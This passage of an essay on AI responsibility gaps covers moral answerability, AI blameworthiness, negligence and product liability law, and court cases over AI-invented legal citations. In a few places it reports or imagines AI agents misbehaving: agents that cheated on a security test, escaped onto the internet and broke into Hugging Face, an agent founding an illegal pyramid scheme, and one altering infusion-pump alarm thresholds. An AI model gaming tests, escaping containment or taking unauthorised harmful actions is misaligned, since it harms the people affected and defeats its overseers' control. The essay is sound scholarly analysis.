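Kiener rejects the view that Carol and Dan, in the last case, are each responsible for only part of the outcome, because it confuses causing part of an outcome with partly causing the whole outcome. If two assassins' bullets are both needed to kill someone, each assassin partly causes the death, which can't be divided between them. For Kiener, even a small contribution makes a person answerable, though someone who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer, and it may be right to approach her before the others.

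The developer, the hospital and the doctor are all answerable to the man with the rare genes, because each contributed to the overdose and had a duty to guard against overdoses. This is a good result, but it depends on the harm being of a familiar kind. Kiener's general duty is to guard against "the risk normally associated with an activity". If an AI system caused a kind of harm that nobody had any reason to guard against, the second condition, the duty, would not be met, and nobody would be to blame or strictly answerable. There may therefore be no abundance of responsibility in the cases that most worry people who believe in the gap.

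### Whether an answer is enough

The injured man may want several things from blame: an explanation of what happened, acknowledgement that it matters to the people who did it, reassurance that it will not happen to anyone else, money for what he has lost, and perhaps the satisfaction of seeing somebody suffer for it. A good answer from the developer provides the explanation and the acknowledgement, and preparing it may lead the developer to find and fix the error, but it does not compensate him for his losses.

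When no one meets the conditions for responsibility, the victim has nobody to resent. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* considers how victims can make sense of such harms, and gives an important role to reactive attitudes, which are feelings, such as resentment, about how others treat us. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite John Danaher's concern that people who want to blame someone, but have no proper target, may look for a scapegoat. Kiener thinks that a fair system of answerability would leave no need for blame unless an inquiry found someone at fault. That seems right for real accidents, since it is a mistake to resent people who took every reasonable care, and hearing how careful they were may help to correct that mistake.

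But an answer is worth something only if the person giving it takes it seriously. The lorry driver has to face the parents, whereas a developer might send a letter in which its lawyers express regret without admitting anything. That letter would give the man some facts but little sign that anybody cared. For victims to get what Kiener promises, someone who knows about the error and can speak for the organisation has to talk to them.

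If a developer's 60 engineers all contributed to a system that injures 1,000 patients a year, they would owe 60,000 individual answers a year, one from each engineer to each patient. Kiener recognises that holding everyone answerable is impractical, and that singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

### Taking responsibility at will

One solution is for someone to take responsibility voluntarily. Kiener (2022), in *Can we bridge AI’s responsibility gap at will?*, argues that people can make themselves answerable for harm caused by AI, before or after it occurs, simply by declaring that they are, much as people give permission by consenting. Kiener rejects Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens's earlier proposal that a military commander can and must agree in advance to be liable to blame and punishment for whatever autonomous weapons under her command do.

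One objection is that saying "I am responsible" does not make it so. Kiener's later paper answers that if many people are already strictly answerable, the volunteer gives others permission to hold her in particular answerable, rather than creating responsibility out of nothing. Choosing her is then no longer arbitrary or unjust. This also explains why only some people can take responsibility in this way. A stranger with no connection to the hospital could offer to answer for the overdose, but the patient would learn nothing from him.

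Kiener is right to prefer answerability to liability here. An innocent person can agree to explain an accident, but agreeing to take the blame does not make her guilty, and punishing her would still be punishing the innocent. Even answerability can be misused. A hospital might press a junior doctor to "take responsibility" for a system she cannot change, which would put her in a moral crumple zone, with her agreement used to justify blaming her. The offer to take responsibility should come from someone who knows enough to explain the error and has enough authority to act on it, and she should face no penalty for declining to make it.

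### Many hands

Such a person may be hard to find, because knowledge and power are often held by different parties. Reed and colleagues point out that several deployers may stand between a developer and a user. Deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer, but they adapt the model for the settings in which harm occurs. Because no one controls the whole chain, putting the full legal burden on one party would make it liable for things outside its knowledge and control.

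Many organisations can be involved in an outcome without creating a responsibility gap. Bleher and Braun describe German hospitals, where the head physician is legally responsible for a department and the management for staff and equipment, and patients can sue the attending physician personally for malpractice. Patients therefore have people to turn to, even though responsibility is spread widely. Bleher and Braun think gaps arise when organisations manage this spread badly, so that nobody feels responsible enough to act, as when each bystander at an accident waits for someone else to help.

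*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, whose median ratings held developers of general-purpose models "highly" to "primarily" responsible for nearly all of 24 risks. Ratings were similarly high for bodies that govern AI, while users and the people affected were rated at most moderately responsible. The experts were judging who should address each risk, based on obligation, capability and causal influence, so their ratings do not show who is to blame for a particular overdose. A hospital may have caused it by ignoring the developer's instructions.

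*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes turning such judgements into numbers. It would trace a harm back to the components that contributed to it and score each party from 0 to 1 on every relevant dimension of responsibility, weighting each dimension by its importance. Kiener would object to reading these scores as shares of a fixed total, as in Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem. He follows Michael Zimmerman, who writes that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie". The scores might still help an investigator decide whom to question first.

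King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a survey of machines that automate research, proposes that responsibility should follow control, knowledge or foreseeability, the capacity to prevent harm, and assigned duty. To see how this works, suppose the developer discovers in March that its dosing system misreads kidney results from one brand of laboratory machine. It emails a warning to the hospital's safety office, where nobody opens it. In April a doctor signs an overdose that looks normal to her:

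| Party | Did it know of the fault? | Could it have stopped this dose? | What was its duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Not after the hospital installed the system | To warn users and correct the fault |
| Hospital | No, but it had the warning | Yes, by suspending the system | To read warnings and pass them on |
| Doctor | No, and nobody told her | Yes, by lowering the dose | To check doses she had reason to doubt |

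King's list includes foreseeability as an alternative to knowledge, so the hospital qualifies because it would have known of the danger if it had done its duty. The doctor does not qualify. If the proposal required actual knowledge, nobody would qualify, because the only party that knew could not stop the dose. That would leave a responsibility gap even though the hospital was obviously careless.

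An assigned duty should count only if it passes tests like those of Porter and colleagues, so a developer could not shift the blame with a contract that makes doctors responsible for detecting every fault. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) gives users the more realistic duty of staying vigilant and correcting the system decisively if signs of failure appear, and the doctor in April saw no such signs.

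King's proposal is also useful before anything goes wrong. The hospital could ask, for each kind of error, whether anyone who would learn of it also has the power and the duty to act. If not, it can send warnings directly to the wards or give the safety office authority to suspend the system. Under the proposal, nobody is to blame in the case of the man with the rare genes, which is the right verdict, though he can still demand an answer.

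### Blaming the AI

One candidate is missing from the table. Most philosophers exclude AI systems as bearers of responsibility, but Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, argue that some systems can deserve blame in one sense. They compare Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit, with Tesber, a self-driving taxi whose main goal is to maximise profit. Each is driving down a narrow lane at night, finds a man lying in the road and runs him over, because stopping would cost money and nobody is watching. Travis is ruthless, and disapproving of him is fitting. The argument that the same holds for Tesber has four steps:

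1. An agent is blameworthy for an act if the act is explained by its lack of a desire for something right or good.
2. AI systems can have desires. On one theory, to desire something is to have a learning system that treats it as a reward, and Tesber's treats profit that way.
3. Tesber has no desire to avoid killing people.
4. This lack explains what it did, because its designers could easily have given it that desire, and it would then have stopped.

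Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä object that robots are like manipulated people, because others designed their goals. Altehenger and colleagues answer that a terrible upbringing might make it unfair to punish Travis but would not make him any less ruthless. They do not claim that Tesber deserves punishment or owes anyone an explanation. Disapproving of Tesber would let people protest, show their commitment to a rule against killing, and start a conversation about what happened.

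The argument depends heavily on its first step. Other theories hold that attributability requires an agent's own value judgements. If they are right, Tesber's lack of a desire is not enough, and Altehenger and colleagues do not claim that Tesber makes such judgements. The fourth step also draws attention to the designers. Tesber would have stopped if they had given it a different goal, so they bear a great deal of responsibility, whether or not the taxi does.

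It is harder to sanction an AI system than to disapprove of it. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) compares a scientist with an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. The scientist knows that what she does now can affect her future, which gives her a reason not to take a harmful shortcut. If the agent takes one, people change things around it, but the process that chose the shortcut is not held accountable. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) agrees that current systems stake no reputation on their claims and that nobody can sanction them as members of a profession. It leaves open whether future systems could take part in such practices, since communities decide who has the standing to be held responsible and have changed those decisions before.

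*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers AI agents whose owners cannot be found. An owner might die while the agent keeps running, or hide behind anonymous shell companies. Searching for a responsible human may then be futile, so the law could sanction the agent itself and ensure that it can always be sanctioned.

Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists in October 2026 that granting AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic World News. The risk is greatest when a responsible human exists and wants to avoid attention. A company could register its agent as a legal person, give it little money and direct every complaint to it. This might work easily, since many people in the matplotlib incident took an agent's side while its operator stayed out of sight.

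His objection is weaker when an agent's owner has died, because there is no living person to obscure. Even then, a special status for ownerless agents would give people a reason to make their agents look ownerless. It would be safer to require a named person or company for every agent and to shut down any agent without one. Authorities can disconnect an agent and freeze the money it controls without treating it as a person.

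## Legal liability based on fault

An injured patient who wants compensation usually has to prove that somebody was at fault, most often through negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm. Knowledge and foreseeability matter here as they do for moral blame, but judges measure them by what a reasonable person would have known. In the chemotherapy case, the doctor's actual beliefs about the dosing system matter much less.

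Courts have decided few cases about harm caused by AI, so lawyers still rely largely on predictions. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that explains how English law probably applies to new technology, published a Legal Statement on AI harms. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) summarises it for personal injury lawyers. The statement does not bind judges, but they are likely to consult it. The Taskforce sees no conceptual obstacle to applying ordinary negligence law to AI.

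### The elements of negligence

American lawyers typically divide negligence into duty, breach, causation and injury, as the legal publication Lawfare explains. The claimant has to show that each is more likely than not. English law is much the same.

| Element | What the patient has to prove | Where knowledge or foresight comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The defendant had to take care to protect people like him | Could someone in that position foresee harm to them? |
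| Breach | The defendant took less care than a reasonable person would | What would a reasonable person have known and expected? |
| Causation | Proper care would have prevented the injury, and the link is not too remote | Was harm of that kind foreseeable? |
| Damage | He suffered a loss that courts compensate | Not at all |

The doctor clearly owes her patient a duty of care. The developer's position is less certain, because it had no direct contact with him. In the Taskforce's example, the developer of a system that reads scans may owe patients a duty if it knew or should have known that errors were likely, would be hard for radiologists to spot, and would cause harm. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce thinks companies that build general-purpose models will generally escape liability when the harm comes from a use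 that they could not foresee or that someone else failed to test.

The legal standard differs most clearly from the moral one on breach. In *Wilsher v Essex* (1987), a junior hospital doctor put a catheter into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery. The English Court of Appeal judged him by the standard of the post he held, regardless of his experience. He escaped liability only because he had asked a senior colleague to check his work. Miller would judge a newly qualified doctor by her own abilities, which makes sense when assigning blame. But a new doctor's mistake injures the patient just as badly as an experienced doctor's, and ordering her to pay for the injury does not condemn her character.

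The reasonable doctor does not know everything, however. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two patients were left paralysed after disinfectant seeped into their anaesthetic through invisible cracks in the glass. They lost their case because no one knew at the time that this could happen. Lord Justice Denning wrote, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." The man with the rare genes would probably lose a negligence claim for the same reason.

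Mandagere reports the Taskforce's similar view that a claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the manner of failure difficult to predict. But a developer may still be liable if the kind of harm was foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into a manhole and an explosion burned him. The boy won because burns from an unguarded lamp were foreseeable, even though nobody could have predicted an explosion. A developer that left out a simple upper limit on doses could likewise be liable for an overdose with an unfamiliar cause.

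Foreseeing a harm does not settle how much trouble a person must take to prevent it. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula in 1947, under which a precaution is required if its cost is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose recalculating a dose takes the doctor three minutes, which cost the hospital £6, and lowers the risk of an overdose from 1% to 0.2%. One overdose in ten causes lasting nerve damage, for which a court would award £50,000:

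- reduction in expected harm: 0.008 × 0.1 × £50,000 = £40
- cost of the check: £6

So she should have checked. The inputs resemble those in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula for blameworthiness, except that the law does not count her own dislike of arithmetic as a burden. English judges weigh the same considerations without a formula.

A professional can also defend herself by showing that a reasonable body of her profession would have acted as she did. This defence could protect much learned carelessness if most oncologists had stopped checking. But since *Bolitho v City and Hackney* (1997), English judges can reject a common practice that has no logical basis, and it is hard to think of a good reason for skipping a three-minute check that prevents serious injuries.

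The patient would probably sue the hospital whether or not it gave its employee enough time to check, because employers have to pay for the negligence of their staff (vicarious liability).

### Proving what caused the injury

A careless person is not liable for an injury that would have happened anyway. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1968), a casualty doctor refused to see a man who had drunk tea containing arsenic. The man died, but his widow's claim failed because any treatment would have come too late to save him.

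In the chemotherapy case, a check that lowers the risk from 1% to 0.2% catches four errors in five. The patient can therefore show that recalculating would probably have saved him. If checks caught only two errors in five, he would lose, even though they would have spared 40 of every 100 patients in his position. English courts generally award nothing for a lost chance of a better medical outcome. This all-or-nothing rule disadvantages patients whose doctors use systems that make hard-to-catch errors.

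Opaque systems make causation harder to prove, and the Taskforce suggests several ways courts might respond. Experts can run the system again with different inputs. If a developer failed to log the original inputs when it should have, a judge can read the patient's evidence generously and the developer's critically. Where science cannot establish what would have happened otherwise, a court might accept proof that the defendant materially increased the risk, as the House of Lords did for workers exposed to asbestos by several employers.

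According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), another rule applies where several parties each breached a duty and contributed to a single harm, but no contribution was necessary or sufficient by itself. The claimant then has to show only that a party's breach materially contributed to the damage. This might help the family of the patient killed by eight small lapses at the developer and the hospital, provided each lapse was bad enough to count as a breach.

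A defendant might also argue that the AI system's own choice broke the chain of causation. The Taskforce compares such a system to a child, whose deliberate act usually does not relieve of liability the adult who carelessly made it possible. The comparison seems fair for an AI agent that someone has given a task and permissions.

The remaining element, damage, depends on luck. A doctor who signs an unchecked dose that turns out to be right owes nothing, however careless she was. Negligence also suits some losses better than others. April, rejected by a biased hiring system, suffered no physical injury and would do better under discrimination law. An American court allowed discrimination claims against the software company Workday to proceed on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers using it, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent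 Causes Harm?* (2026). Under that theory, Workday could be directly liable.

### The duty to verify

The clearest rulings on what a professional should know about AI concern lawyers who filed citations invented by AI. Most of these rulings discipline the lawyers with sanctions rather than award compensation, but they show that judges give little weight to the excuse that the software made the mistake.

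In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York case, lawyers for an airline passenger filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, records that when the court questioned these decisions, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the supposed opinions, which also came from ChatGPT. The judge found bad faith, citing the lawyers' "conscious avoidance". He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Their ignorance was clearly culpable because they could have looked the cases up and had been told that something was wrong.

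The High Court in London dealt with two such cases together in *Ayinde* (2025). In one, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, a solicitor had relied on his client's research, and 18 of the 45 authorities were fictitious. The court referred both lawyers to their regulators. It held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources even when someone else did it, so the solicitor could not excuse himself by saying that he had never used the software.

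American courts became stricter in 2026:

- In February the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 for failing to verify a brief that AI had largely written, and for not being forthcoming about it.
- In April a federal judge fined a California lawyer mainly for failing to supervise a colleague who had filed fabricated citations, as Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) reports.
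- In June another federal appeals court, in the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), sanctioned two immigration lawyers over nonexistent cases and misattributed quotations. It fined them $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months.
- Five days later, a judge in Mississippi removed all four lawyers from a case in which both sides had cited inventions, according to the law firm Steptoe.

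A Delaware ruling reported in November shows that control still matters. Three lawyers had broken professional rules, but the judge fined only two. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that Charlotin's database contained about 712 decisions by the end of 2025. The database had 1,455 by 17 May 2026. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, found 2,184 in the 10 October version, of which 1,492 were American. Of 587 American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill counted 116 with a professional sanction, and the median payment, where there was one, was $3,000. The totals can't be used to estimate how often AI invents citations,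 since nobody knows how many filings used it without trouble. But after more than 2,000 published decisions, no lawyer can plausibly call the danger unforeseeable.

Buying a specialist product is no defence either. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found invented or false content in 17% to 33% of answers from legal research tools that look up real documents. Newer tools are probably better, but in April 2026 a federal appeals court warned a lawyer who had used one that the risk remains.

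The duty to verify is easy to justify for legal citations, because looking up a case takes a few minutes and settles whether it exists. It is harder to apply to a radiologist who cannot independently check what her system finds in a scan. For her, reasonable care has to mean choosing a suitable system, learning which patients it handles badly and asking for another test when the stakes justify it.

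The Taskforce thinks that a professional can also be negligent for failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have used it. Its example is a solicitor who does not suggest an AI tool for reviewing a huge number of documents. Similarly, if a dosing system makes dangerous doses much rarer, a doctor who insists on the old method may one day have to defend that choice in court.

### Companies that blame the software

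In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives after his grandmother died. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Another page on the site stated that the airline did not give the reduction after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

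A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which has elements similar to those of other kinds of negligence. The airline owed its customer, Moffatt, a duty of care, its chatbot's statement was misleading, it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money. He had no reason to think that one part of the website was less reliable than another. The tribunal awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

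Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found this remarkable, since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The tribunal did not ask whether Air Canada could have foreseen that particular answer, but the kind of harm was foreseeable because customers rely on what an airline tells them about fares.

The decision binds no other court, and it offers limited guidance for harder cases because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so nobody examined what testing would have been reasonable. An airline that could prove careful testing might have won. SCL reports that in England the Taskforce expects a person or company to be liable for a chatbot's misstatements if they have adopted, authorised or held them out as their own. That would cover most chatbots on company websites.

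California now has a statute barring the kind of defence that the tribunal rejected in Air Canada's case. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to any defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, such a defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". An analysis for the California Legislature gives the example of an AI system that misdiagnoses a patient, where the defendant might otherwise deny responsibility because the system acted independently.

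The same section lets defendants raise any other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability or somebody else's fault. Suppose a Californian hospital's AI agent raises the alarm thresholds on the infusion pumps and a patient dies. The hospital cannot argue that the agent acted on its own. It can still argue that no reasonable hospital would have expected this, that the patient would have died anyway, or that the developer should bear part of the loss. The family must still prove negligence or some other ground of liability.

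The forbidden argument and the permitted one about foreseeability may both rest on the same evidence, that the agent did something surprising, so judges will have to separate them. They could sensibly do this by asking what the hospital could have expected and prevented when it gave the agent access to the pumps, regardless of who or what chose the harmful action.

### When reasonable care is not enough

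AB 316 does not help a victim if everyone was careful. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* (October 2026), Hawthorne asked whether negligence is an adequate framework for harm caused by AI agents if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties.

Reasonable care does not eliminate the risk of driving either, and negligence law has covered road accidents for a century. AI agents may differ in the share of accidents that are somebody's fault. If carelessness causes 90 of every 100 road injuries, most victims have someone to sue. But if a developer and a hospital take every reasonable precaution with an agent and it still injures 20 patients a year, none of the 20 can win a negligence claim. As people remove more of the avoidable errors, a larger share of victims have to bear their own losses.

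A company could reduce its liability by replacing employees with AI agents that make the same mistakes. If a human assistant carelessly uses kidney test results from three months ago, the hospital is vicariously liable even if it chose and trained her well. In English law, no one can be vicariously liable for an AI agent, because the agent is not a person and cannot commit a legal wrong.

The Taskforce's final statement largely closes this loophole for hospitals, which have a "non-delegable" duty to treat patients safely, meaning they cannot pass it on. Mishcon de Reya reports that the Taskforce concluded that a party with such a duty is likely to be liable if AI causes harm the party had to guard against, even if it was not negligent in allowing the AI's use. It is less clear whether a hospital is liable if the system did as well as any careful clinician could have, as with the man with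 the rare genes. The loophole also remains open for the many businesses that have no such duty to the people their agents might harm.

Scholars disagree about how serious the problem is. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, observes that many expect developers and deployers to escape liability, and attributes this to their assumption that AI is uniquely disruptive. Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, gives a qualified defence of negligence liability for the development and release of general-purpose models. He notes that the United States does little to regulate these models before release, so for now the courts must handle most of the risk.

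The defenders are right that negligence can cover more than the moment when the agent goes wrong. One question the Taskforce considers relevant is whether it was reasonable to use AI at all. A hospital may have no way to predict an agent's next move but still be negligent for connecting it to the pumps, leaving it unwatched overnight or ignoring reports of similar failures. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) recounts one such failure, the hack of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents got onto the internet while trying to cheat on a security test and broke into the platform Hugging Face.

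Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, thinks liability should depend on how the person and the agent worked together, since the user may not have fully chosen the harmful path and the developer may not have specifically foreseen it. Yao distinguishes pure tool use, collaborative planning and "autonomous drift". Ordinary rules on defective products and warnings can govern pure tool use. For the other two, Yao draws on the law about people who act together. A user who spends an afternoon refining a plan with an agent has many chances to notice where the plan is heading, so it is reasonable to expect more of her than of someone who typed one sentence and left.

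Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard classify AI agents by how risky they are and whether anyone can answer for them. Farrar describes their comparison with medieval English animal law. A city's advice chatbot is like a Pomeranian and a system that ranks emergency patients is like a pit bull, and both have owners who can be liable. A model with no owner is like a fox if it is mostly harmless and a wolf if it is dangerous. The scheme helps decide which systems need close regulation, but it does not by itself explain why the owner of a dangerous system should be liable after doing everything right.

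### Regulators and knowledge without control

Regulators face a similar difficulty before anyone is injured. Reed and colleagues explain that regulation usually assumes a firm can foresee and control the risks of its activity. They cite Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor's argument that accountability makes sense only if the same party has knowledge and control. But the developer of an AI agent may know how it fails, while the bank that uses it may be able to switch it off. A 2026 review for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority accepted that regulators may be unable to identify who is responsible for a decision made through AI.

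One response is to impose liability for failing to achieve a required result, whatever the cause. European data protection law does this as written, and regulators have rejected a system's autonomy as an excuse. The Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that wrongly flagged thousands of benefit applicants from minorities for suspected fraud. It argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the data protection authority rejected this. Reed and colleagues think the standard is less strict in practice, because regulators rarely punish a firm severely if it followed their guidance. They call this a duty of "due diligence", stricter than reasonable care but well short of a guarantee.

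They also point out that firms have an incentive not to monitor their agents closely, because monitoring produces evidence of what a firm knew, and a firm that barely looks can plead ignorance. The "should have known" standard in negligence is meant to remove this advantage, but it does so only if the claimant can show what proper monitoring would have revealed, which is difficult without records. The Taskforce suggests that judges read the evidence against a party that failed to keep records. This suggestion is more important than it looks, because without it a hospital might be safer in court if it never measured its error rate.

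### Crimes that nobody intended

Criminal law usually requires a guilty state of mind, so ignorance is an excuse more often than it is in a claim for compensation. A person intends a result if she aims at it. In English law, she is reckless if she knows of a risk and unreasonably takes it. A doctor who never thought that the dose might be wrong neither intended the harm it caused nor was reckless about it.

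If her patient died, prosecutors could consider gross negligence manslaughter, which requires an exceptionally bad breach and a serious and obvious risk of death. In *R v Rose* (2017), an optometrist failed to examine the back of a boy's eyes properly and so missed signs of the condition that killed him months later. The Court of Appeal quashed the optometrist's conviction because the risk had to be obvious from what she knew at the time, not from what a proper examination would have shown. A doctor who skipped the check could therefore be negligent without being guilty of manslaughter.

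The excuse is stronger when a user sets a lawful goal and an agent chooses unlawful means. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Joshua Krook imagines someone who tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and returns weeks later to find it has set up an illegal pyramid scheme. The agent has hired people online to register the company and run meetings. The user did not intend a crime, the developer did not foresee one, and the hired people may each have known only about one harmless task. The agent cannot be guilty because it is not a legal person.

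The user is in a worse position if she knew that the agent tended to break rules and gave it her bank details anyway. That could be reckless, but only some crimes can be committed recklessly, and fraud generally requires dishonesty. If she discovers the scheme and carries on with it, she can no longer use ignorance as an excuse.

Krook also considers a user who wants one crime but whose agent commits a more serious one. He suggests that she is responsible if the agent's crime was of the same kind and she foresaw it as possible. This test has been too broad for English law since *R v Jogee* (2016), in which the Supreme Court held that foreseeing an accomplice's crime is evidence of intending to help with it, but is not enough in itself for liability.

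Krook assesses the liability of four parties, one of them the AI agent, in each of five scenarios. Of the 20 outcomes, a party is clearly liable in only one and escapes liability in nine. The AI agent accounts for five of those nine because it is not a person. The count does not measure how often real crimes would go unpunished.

To close the gap, Krook proposes making it an offence to knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards, and holding users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. The first proposal is easy to defend because it punishes a choice. Under the second, someone who took every sensible precaution could still be convicted, so it is open to Duff's objection to pollution offences. The case for dropping the fault requirement is much stronger for compensation, which does not condemn the person who pays it.

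## Legal liability without fault

The man with the rare genes would probably lose a negligence claim, because everyone who had a part in his overdose took reasonable care. He might still win under strict liability, which does not depend on fault. He would not have to show that anyone knew of the danger or should have expected it.

### Why the law sometimes ignores fault

Legal systems have long applied strict liability to people who keep wild animals or use explosives, and later to makers of defective products. One reason is that somebody has to bear the loss. In the hospital example, 20 dangerous doses reach patients each year. If one in ten causes lasting nerve damage and nobody is liable, two patients a year each bear a loss of £50,000. A developer that has to pay can recover the money by charging £10 more for each of the 10,000 recommendations.

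Public insurance could spread the loss just as well, so spreading the loss does not explain why the developer in particular should pay. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the costs of accidents should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. Suppose the developer's engineers know of a redesign that would cost £60,000 a year and prevent both injuries. Outsiders do not know of it, so no patient could prove that the developer was negligent not to adopt it. If the developer must pay the patients £100,000 regardless of fault, it will adopt the redesign to save money. It would not spend £150,000 on a different redesign, because compensating the patients would be cheaper. Strict liability therefore gives the developer a reason to take precautions that a court would never have discovered, provided they cost less than compensation.

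The remaining reason is that an injured patient would find it hard to prove fault. The developer has the code, the test results and the records of earlier failures, while the patient has only his injury and perhaps a printout of the dose.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

These reasons influenced the European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, which replaces a directive from 1985. It calls liability without fault the only adequate way to apportion the risks of modern technology fairly. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Because a directive binds states rather than companies, a patient in a country that misses the deadline cannot simply invoke the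 new rules against a developer. Judges there must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible.

Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but an AI system counts as a new product once an update or continued learning substantially changes it. A dosing system that a hospital bought in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules later.

The directive settles an old dispute by classifying software as a product, whether it runs on the hospital's computers or in the cloud. The developer counts as its manufacturer. So does a hospital that builds a system for its own use, or substantially modifies someone else's without the developer's consent and puts it into service. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software.

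Only people can claim, not companies, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, or loss of data that they do not use for work at all. The directive does not cover discrimination or purely financial losses, so it would not help someone like April, or a passenger whom an airline's chatbot misled about a fare.

Information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not defective even though its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours, when it should have said minutes. A chatbot that recommends a wrong dose resembles both that newspaper and a faulty medical device, and courts will have to decide which comparison is better.

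### What counts as a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use it, which other products it will interact with, and whether it keeps learning after the sale. The drafters add that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. They treat the unpredictability as the manufacturer's choice, whereas Matthias thought it excused the manufacturer.

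Manufacturers cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect, so a notice that AI can make mistakes would not protect the developer. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. People predictably stop checking some AI systems, and a developer can hardly call this learned carelessness an abuse of its product. Foreseeability therefore still has a role, but it applies more to users' behavior than to software failures.

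The test sets no acceptable error rate. If the dosing system makes fewer dangerous errors than careful doctors do, the developer could argue that it makes patients safer. A patient who received an overdose because the system misread the units could answer that nobody expects a medical device to confuse units. The patient has the better argument, because a carmaker with an excellent safety record is still liable for a car whose brakes fail. The developer's argument is stronger if nothing malfunctioned. For example, a system may be safe enough in law even if its doses cause ten cases of nerve damage for each recurrence of cancer they prevent, a trade-off many patients would reject.

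### Evidence and presumptions

The patient still has to prove the defect, his injury and the causal link between them. With an opaque system, this could be as hard as proving negligence. Under the European Union's directive, once he has made his claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The developer may have to compile new documents from its data, and the court can require it to present them in a form that he can understand. In some situations, the court also has to presume part of his case:

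| What the patient shows | What the court presumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The developer did not disclose evidence as ordered | A defect | It withholds its test results |
| The product breaks a safety rule meant to prevent such harm | A defect | It keeps no logs although the law requires them |
| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the harm | A defect | It recommends ten times the usual dose |
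| The product is defective, and this kind of harm is typical of the defect | The causal link | It doubles some doses, and he has a typical overdose injury |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever he has shown to be likely, or both | Nobody can reconstruct how it arrived at the dose |

The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. The presumption for excessive difficulty was written with AI in mind, and the patient does not have to explain how the system works or why that makes proof difficult. It helps him a lot in countries where courts normally demand a high degree of probability, because he only has to show that a defect is likely. It may add little in Ireland, where claimants in civil cases need only show that something is more likely than not.

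The presumption about missing logs also reduces the advantage firms can gain under negligence law by not monitoring their systems, at least where the law requires logs.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A developer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This "development risk defence" partly brings foreseeability back, but it is much harder to use than a plea of reasonable care, because the developer bears the burden of proof and is judged against the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, not what a reasonable developer would have known. In a 1997 case about the old directive, an adviser to the Court of Justice suggested that research published only in a local Chinese-language journal in Manchuria might not count as accessible. The relevant period lasts as long as the developer controls the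 product, for example by being able to update it, so a discovery made after the sale can probably defeat the defence.

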